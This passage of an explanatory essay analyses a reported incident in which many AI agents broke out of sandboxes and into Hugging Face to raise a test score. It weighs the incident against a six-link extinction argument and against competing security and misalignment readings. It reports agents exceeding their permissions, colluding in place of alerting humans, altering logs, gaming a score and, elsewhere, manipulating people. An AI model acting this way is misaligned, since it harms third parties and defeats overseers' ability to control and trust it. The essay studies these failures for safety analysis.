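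The transcripts show that the agents also knew people would object and carried on anyway, according to the public radio station KLCC (2026). Researchers found it striking that the agents preferred working with one another to alerting a human. At least one agent refused to join in because it recognised the activity as malicious.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident, and six days was a short time to read the work of 1,200 agents. Wijk and colleagues also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' written reasoning isn't always reliable. Still, the investigators had access to the site, and the broad outline matches what OpenAI has admitted.

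### How far along the chain

The attack can be set against the six links.

| Link | What the incident shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capable system | Agents could break into a real company | The ability to overpower a state, let alone everyone |
| Conflicting goals | Agents pursued a score by means they knew people opposed | A goal that human survival gets in the way of |
| Escape from correction | Agents left their sandboxes, organised for days and tried to alter logs | Staying active after their makers try to stop them |
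| Physical means | Access to more computers | Laboratories, factories, weapons |
| Killing nearly everyone | Nothing | The whole step |
| Death of the survivors | Nothing | The whole step |

The evidence on the second link is probably the most valuable. The agents sought access and information to get a test score, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Unlike the boat in *Coast Runners*, they also damaged someone else's property. Harming people was not their goal, though, and they would have had no further use for Hugging Face once they had their score.

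On the third link, the incident raises more concern about the safeguards than about humanity's survival. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated in large numbers, and any plan that relies on separate AI systems checking one another has to take that into account. But OpenAI had weakened the safeguards itself, and it has since tightened security and added monitoring. An AI that kept a hidden copy of itself running, as Sable did, would be much further along than these agents were.

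How many percentage points the attack should add to someone's estimate of extinction depends on their estimates for the other links. Suppose it persuades two people to raise their estimates for both the second and third links by half. The product of all six then rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. One person, who had put extinction at 10%, now puts it at about 22%. The other, who had put it at 0.1% because she thinks killing the survivors is nearly impossible, now puts it at about 0.2%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and the second can be alarmed by the attack and still think extinction very unlikely.

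### Bad motives or bad locks

Yudkowsky and Soares see the summer's events as partial confirmation of their views. In an essay for the first anniversary of their book, they and their colleague Duncan Sabien describe swarms of agents that cheated on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. They also mention a similar incident at Anthropic, where agents manipulated people. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. People who had called such behaviour science fiction ought to admit that it has happened. The manipulation is also a small step towards the fourth link.

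Zack Korman, who works in computer security, sees the attack as a security failure with ordinary remedies. On this view, anyone who runs hundreds of programs with hacking tools and weak isolation should expect a break-in, whatever motives people attribute to the programs. Stronger barriers, fewer permissions and somebody who reads the logs are among the remedies that companies already use against careless or dishonest staff. Newport agrees that it was negligence, and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will win a race.

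These readings are partly compatible, since both the agents and the people who left the security weak can be at fault. But they have different implications for later models. If weak security was the problem, better security will work for the next generation too. If training produced agents that will do whatever raises their score, better security will work only until an agent is capable enough to get past it. Korman's reading is the more practical guide to this year's models, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because the agents in July found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

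More investigation could help decide between them. METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes after incidents like this one, The Decoder reports. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's proposed fix deals with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It also wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. If agents that tamper with a scoring program refuse to do anything that could injure a person, that would favour Korman's view. If they treat both as ways to get a higher score, a stronger sandbox would do little to solve the problem.
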